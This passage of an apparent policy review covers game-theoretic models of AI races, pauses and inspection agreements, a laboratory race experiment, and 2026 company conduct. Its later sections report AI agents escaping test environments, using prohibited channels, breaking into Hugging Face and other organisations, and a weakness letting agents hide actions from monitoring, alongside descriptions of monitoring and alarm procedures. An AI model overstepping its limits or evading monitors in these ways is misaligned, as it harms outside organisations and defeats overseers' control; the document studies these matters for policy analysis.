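| 1.0 or more | Any |

The lag in detecting cheating matters only between the two cutoffs of the original model. In that range, firms pace only if they detect cheating soon enough, and the less dangerous the technology seems, the sooner they must detect it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

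Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR. Besides testing systems, embedded evaluators can publish reports that shorten the lag before rivals see a firm's progress. The model leaves out any danger from systems that a company uses internally but has not released. That danger would make a long lag worse.

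### Stopping first or stopping second

Faster information can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good. Danger comes only from advancing, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival already had. A firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

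In the numerical example, advancing is so dangerous that both firms should stop immediately. The hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster ends it. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If it arrives faster, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, and they may go too far while they wait.

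Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. The next table uses their example, with only about an 8 percent chance (odds of 0.09) that the rival is willing to stop, and gives the value of four plans per unit of current profit. A firm can stop on a date that willing firms have agreed on, hoping that its rival does the same. It can race until it learns that its rival has stopped. It can stop first and hope that its rival follows after learning this, or it can race forever.

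| Average delay of news | Stop on the agreed date | Race until news arrives | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news takes 3 units, stopping on the agreed date is better than waiting for confirmation that the other firm has stopped, so the agreement can hold, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. When news takes 1 unit, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops on the agreed date. Stopping first is still too risky, so both race until disaster. When news takes half a unit, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh's result shows that the probability of an endless race between two willing firms falls toward zero as trust grows, but it does not rule out such a race when trust is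 this low.

Transparency helps a firm that is prepared to stop first, because its rival can follow sooner. But it weakens an agreement to stop together, because each firm loses less by waiting to check that the other has stopped. If the firms trust each other very little, a moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that worked when monitoring was poor. With more trust, this happens over a smaller range of monitoring speeds, and eventually not at all.

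### Why the results differ

The models in which information is dangerous differ from those in which it helps in what players see and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so close rivals know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing. A firm has less to gain from a burst of speed if it expects its rival to notice and match it, whereas a team that chooses once has no response to consider.

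An outside evaluator could use this difference by telling rivals when a company breaks a limit but keeping the company's exact position private. A report that a company has kept to the agreed pace helps its rivals keep to it too, while a report that it is only slightly behind may make both companies hurry. Keeping positions private would not always work, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model the leader sometimes has to see that its follower has caught up. Knowledge of a rival's safety work also matters. In the extended Armstrong race, a follower that knew about the leader's safety research was more willing to lose, which gave the leader more time.

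### An agreement with a clock

Gan combines monitoring and response in an agreement between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both promise to halt capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each can cheat by advancing in secret. The payoffs before any spending on inspections are as follows.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
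| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan builds these payoffs from a value of 1 for survival and 4 for control over the technology. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, so when both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and has no evidence for the values of survival and control. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries advance and each gets 1.0.

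Inspections can change this. The leader proposes how much monitoring to buy, and both countries pay for it before they decide whether to comply. If one secretly advances and inspectors discover it in time, the other restarts and the race resumes, which is worth 1.0 to the cheater. If the discovery comes too late, the cheater gets 3.2. With a 32 percent chance of discovery in time, a cheater expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most of it.

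The discovery has to come within the response window, the time that a country has to act before a secret advance succeeds. Gan measures the follower's window by the time it would need to draw level with the halted leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. If inspectors make discoveries at a rate of *m* per month and the window lasts *w* months, the chance of discovery in time is

1 − e^(−*m* × *w*).

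A 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months requires a discovery rate *m* of about 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Gan's model subtracts 27 from each country's payoff per unit of *m*, so this rate lowers each payoff by 0.86. Both countries are willing to accept that reduction because a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race.

The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's capability changes. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that begins later has more chips from the start and catches up with the leader sooner. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and inspections cost more.

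| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring cost for each country | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5, the whole gain from cooperating, in month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for them.

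An inspection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up after 8.6 months. Inspectors who guarantee to detect cheating within a year could discover it ten months after it starts, when the leader has already lost its lead.

Gan's minimum level of monitoring is meant to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut this to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that doubts its estimate of the other side's payoffs may not accept the minimum level.

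### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time. Each date in the table is the last month in which both countries would still support the agreement.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
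| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Deterrence does not fail at month 31.8, because the planned pause then has only 4.2 months left. The follower needs longer than that to catch up, so it could not complete a secret advance before the scheduled restart.

If the follower matches the leader's safety research, the pause lasts longer without any change in the window, so restraint and safety research are complements here. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month mutual pause leaves a 2.3 percent probability of catastrophe if the follower does safety research at its usual slower rate, and 1.6 percent if it matches the leader. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the risk under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from cooperating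 from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, each country will pay more for inspections, and a window of 5.4 months is enough.

This result requires inspectors to verify safety research, the choice that is hardest to verify. They may be able to count the chips in a safety programme, but they would also have to tell whether the programme was cover for capability research. Gan calculates that the extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by 27 percent, but he argues that the increase could be small if the same inspections cover both the slowdown and the safety research. The countries could avoid part of the verification problem by doing the safety research jointly or publishing it.

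The dates also depend on whether losing means being overtaken temporarily or reaching the final milestone second. Gan treats being overtaken at the frozen frontier as decisive. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the halted leader and then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower's cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead can do lasting harm.

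Replacing the chosen risks with those from Gan's simulation changes the agreement more than most of these adjustments do. A race that begins at the start of the pause then has an 80 percent probability of catastrophe, so a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the other side. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the original price of monitoring.

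The window still shrinks in most of these variations, but none of the dates is a forecast. Even when an agreement can hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Gan solves the game for one review date at a time. An agreement could last longer if countries expected to renew it repeatedly, because they would have more to lose by cheating, but false alarms could end it sooner.

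### Counting chips

The outcome in most of these cases depends on how much monitoring costs, and nobody has yet run the inspections that would show this. Proposals for inspections under AI agreements usually start with chips. Gan cites research finding that outsiders can detect computing power, monitor its use, and distinguish training from inference.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out one method for checking compliance with limits on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would use them to check that the declared run produced the snapshots. Governments would also track sales of specialised chips so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. These checks could show whether a developer had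 broken a limit on the size or type of training, but not whether a permitted run served safety or capability.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a fuller system. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. As Gan describes it, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, all training would take place in audited clusters, and research would be open to view. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9-month pause in Gan's example, but the comparison is rough because the countries in his example pause at a lower level of capability.

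Nuclear arms control offers a standard for judging such plans. Gan cites an American assessment of the START treaty that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. Counting chips does only the first. Judging whether a violation matters would require a reliable estimate of how much capability a given number of hidden chips could produce, and nobody has one.

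In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research achieves only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. If this is because the follower has few chips, rather than many that it uses badly, inspectors would have to find a programme a small fraction of the size of the leader's.

Inspections can also give secrets away. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's monitoring price includes money and staff but not this danger. If access to the leader's data centres and research let the follower learn from the leader twice as fast, the follower's initial catch-up time would fall to about eight months, as in the earlier example of open publication. That is barely above the 6.9 months the agreement requires.

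The tools needed for pacing are unfinished. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, urging the United States government to support an international effort to develop them. Embedded evaluators are closer to use, but companies have accepted them voluntarily and within one country, where the evaluators do not have to satisfy a foreign government.

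An agreement could also keep the window in Gan's model from shrinking so quickly by limiting new chips. The window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if neither country could add to its stock, a secret programme would be no faster in month 24 than in month 1. Large numbers of new chips are also among the easier things for inspectors to find. Customers would bear much of the cost, because the same chips serve them, and both governments would have to give up an economic advantage as well as a military one. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed, so his model cannot show whether the longer agreement would justify these losses.

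## What experiments and company conduct show

In the models described so far, the modeller decides how developers respond to danger and to each other. A laboratory experiment on a simplified AI race and the conduct of AI companies between 2023 and 2026 give some evidence of how people actually respond.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. They analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more points straight away. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone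 further won 100 points, worth £2.

Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The next table gives the points players could expect if they never changed their choice, according to the experimenters' formulas, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

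| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Observed Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

A player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival expects only about 5 points. So at 60 and 90 percent, if players never change their choice, all-Safe and all-Unsafe play are both equilibria. At 90 percent, all-Safe play is worth more than eight times as much as all-Unsafe play, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

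Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would choose Safe more often at a risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. In the race model by Han and colleagues, with the same speed advantage of 1.5, players drift toward UNSAFE at a risk of 60 percent and toward SAFE at 90 percent. Players in the experiment showed no such difference, though its rules differed from the model's and they had only one race in which to learn.

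The experimenters added the 10 percent group after many people had behaved differently from the original predictions. It ran between November 2024 and July 2025, after the other groups had finished. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The higher rate of Unsafe choices may therefore partly reflect differences between the participants. The difference in rates is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and the dependence between partners.

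The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what a player did next. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In the regression the experimenters had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

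The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, and barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the reverse, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these patterns as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

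The results modestly support models in which developers respond to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over those in which each developer chooses once. They provide little evidence about a shared catastrophe, because a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players had reason to worry about a rival's recklessness only because it might make them lose the race.

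The experiment also cannot separate the four levers. Safe development was a single option that moved a player half a step less than Unsafe and earned fewer points. A player could not do safety research while going at full speed, or run a test before deciding. Someone who chose Unsafe may have been unwilling to lose time, points, or both. A third option that moved players 1.5 steps without risk, for fewer points, would help distinguish these motives.

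### Pauses and delays

Companies can choose how fast to develop AI separately from how much safety research to do, but their decisions are not experiments. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without competitors, and most of what is known about its pauses comes from OpenAI. Its motives were also mixed. A company that pauses after a security failure may want to reduce danger, reassure customers, avoid lawsuits or head off regulation.

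In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the models it meant to release and held back its largest planned run. This followed a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have cyber capabilities at the level its safety policy calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

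OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a 31 August post, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

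| What the company stopped | For how long | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | Company post, 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Company posts, August and September |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Company report in late September; restart announced on 23 October |
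| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | Press report, 28 September |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Company post, 31 August |

These pauses lasted days or weeks, much shorter than the months or years in the models. In Gan's scenario, even a complete two-week halt at the start of the takeoff period would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to about 73.5 percent. OpenAI's August pause was partial. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

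The cost is hard to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and the loss that matters most in a race model, the value of the delayed training.

OpenAI combined slowing down with safety research in August, at least in part. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources toward safety while it paused frontier training. This resembles the pause with safety research in Gan's list of rules, which lowered risk far more than a pause that gave all computing power to customers. OpenAI did not publish how much it shifted to safety, so outsiders can't tell which of these two pauses its own was closer to.

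The pause also held up safety research. OpenAI could resume work on Astra only after moving it into more secure environments, and the company prioritized safety and alignment work because some of it was on hold too. In Gan's model, a laboratory can stop capability research and keep studying its models without interruption. But if the models themselves are the security problem, the laboratory must first build a secure environment for studying them.

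The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. Unless competitors had other sources, they did not know for 22 days that OpenAI was training its most capable models again. That is twice the length of the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that could restart unseen for that long would find it easier to break a promise to pace. OpenAI had made no such promise to its rivals, so the delay in announcing the restart did not break an agreement.

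None of these cases shows whether one company's pause leads others to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in August, but Anthropic had found security failures of its own, so the companies may have been reacting to similar problems rather than to each other.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a company acting on an alarm. The company gave up a planned release after a bad result in internal tests, as the firms do in Choi and colleagues' model. However, the evidence is a single press report.

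Anthropic has weakened its promises about pausing. Its earlier safety policy committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the version that took effect in February 2026 no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. In Carlsmith's terms, the company is still prepared to burn a lead but no longer promises to drop out of the race. Similarly, a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be only as safe as its lead allows. The change also shows that a rival could not rely much on the earlier promise, because Anthropic was free to rewrite it.

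### Computing power for safety research

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence, spread over four years (Gan). If the company's total computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total by the end of the four years. OpenAI later disbanded the alignment team, which reportedly never received the promised share.

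Outsiders could not have checked the pledge against published accounts, because the available figures do not separate safety research from other work. Gan collects several estimates of how the two companies divide their spending on computing power.

| Company and period | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
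| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's registration statement, a document for investors, and the others come from outside analysts. All of the shares include some safety work, and they change quickly. If the two estimates are comparable, OpenAI's research share fell by about 25 percentage points in a year, five times the entire share that Gan assumes a laboratory spends on safety. A company could therefore multiply its safety research, or end it, without visibly changing these figures.

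Gan also cites a 2024 article in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For a company that uses half of its computing power for research and development, a third of that half would be about 17 percent of its total computing power, more than three times Gan's assumed share. No published figure shows how close any company is to this target.

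### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

Companies have been more willing to let outsiders test their systems. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the research organisation METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for a trial assessment. METR was studying the danger from agents that the companies used internally, and a test shortly before public release would come too late to catch that danger.

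Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic pledged in September to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI then promised to match the pledge, the news agency ANI reported. This is one of the few cases in which one company's precaution visibly led to another's. Accepting evaluators slows a developer only a little, though, so the case is weak evidence about whether a rival would also match a slowdown.

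Outside access has already produced useful findings. The Straits Times reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

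The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, extends this approach to more of the industry. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, including whether they could gain access to outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
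- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

The Accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties, puts no government agency in charge, and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Since the companies hire their own auditors, the auditors may face the same pressure to be lenient that credit-rating agencies did. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company that fails an audit can keep its place in the race. In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race at all.

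The signatories met with US officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. An auditor hired in late December would have about a month before the first board review, so the early reports will probably describe procedures more than results.

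According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government examines frontier models before companies release them. The incidents of 2026 happened at an earlier stage, during training and testing.

### Systems that got out before release

The July attack is the clearest evidence about containment. During tests of their cyber skills, several models with reduced safeguards communicated through prohibited channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune does not name. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model it had never meant to release.

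Anthropic had similar problems. The Anadolu news agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's AI models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. The earliest breach happened in April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic paused its training environments and the cyber evaluations that outside organisations ran for it. In the race models, evaluation may fail to reduce risk but never adds to it, whereas these tests let AI models use dangerous abilities against real organisations.

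These incidents contradict Choi and colleagues' simplifying assumption that a system does no harm until its developer releases it. A company's own researchers still run a system that it withholds, often with fewer safeguards so that they can measure what it can do. A race model should therefore include a separate hazard for unreleased systems, and containment lowers this hazard.

A modeller cannot estimate the size of that hazard from the incidents. Nobody died or permanently lost control, and a record of break-ins at a few companies does not give a monthly chance of catastrophe. The number of incidents is also uncertain. The Straits Times reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after reviewing past activity that it had missed at the time. Companies that search their records less thoroughly would find fewer incidents and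 so seem safer.

Containment also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much as the activity it monitors. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and larger automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI previously monitored only some of the runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol.

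OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alarm. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because stopping is the default, a team under pressure can't simply treat a doubtful alarm as a mistake. OpenAI has not published how often staff receive such alarms or how often they pause in response, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of alarms lead to a pause.

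Containment fits the one-variable models better than the other measures in these cases. It slowed frontier research, as safety does in the Armstrong model. However, much of the delay came from rebuilding environments that OpenAI might have secured earlier, and some of that delay should not recur. Monitoring will continue to take resources for as long as the AI models run.

### Which measures companies adopt

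Most race models assume that a developer compares how much safety a measure adds with how much speed or profit it sacrifices. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, whose writer often reasons this way, explains when the assumption fails. The assumption does suit a developer that takes the risks seriously but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind. It also suits a company whose safety-minded staff can bargain for changes up to some total loss of speed or profit, because the staff will ask for whatever gives the most protection within that limit.

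The assumption works badly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, the public or employees who have not thought much about the problem. The company then adopts the least burdensome measure that satisfies them. How much usefulness the company would lose from a measure still helps predict whether it will accept it, but the writer thinks this loss may account for less than half of the difficulty of getting the measure adopted. How easily people can understand a demand, who happens to support it and whether anyone can verify it may matter more.

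In a hypothetical example, one safety measure cuts the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and slows the company by 1 percent, but only the company's own researchers can tell whether it works. Another cuts the risk by 1 point and slows the company by 2 percent, but an auditor can confirm that it works in a day. A careful developer in a hurry would choose the first, while a company that mainly needs a clean audit would choose the second, even though it reduces risk less and slows the company more.

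What companies have done since July is consistent with this argument. They have isolated their test environments, cut off internet access and agreed to audits, all of which outsiders can understand and, in principle, check. They have made no comparable commitment about how much safety research they will do. A simpler explanation is that the incidents were failures of containment and the companies fixed what had failed. The cases cannot show which explanation is right, and the post gives no data for its argument.

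The same reasoning casts doubt on Gan's ceiling on monthly hazard. A ceiling should lead a developer to the most efficient mix of measures, because it leaves the choice open, but the Redwood writer thinks regulators are very unlikely to impose one that works. The writer expects companies to run something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of an AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact limit. If a company reports that it is below an official ceiling, the writer would doubt the risk estimate before doubting the level of the ceiling.
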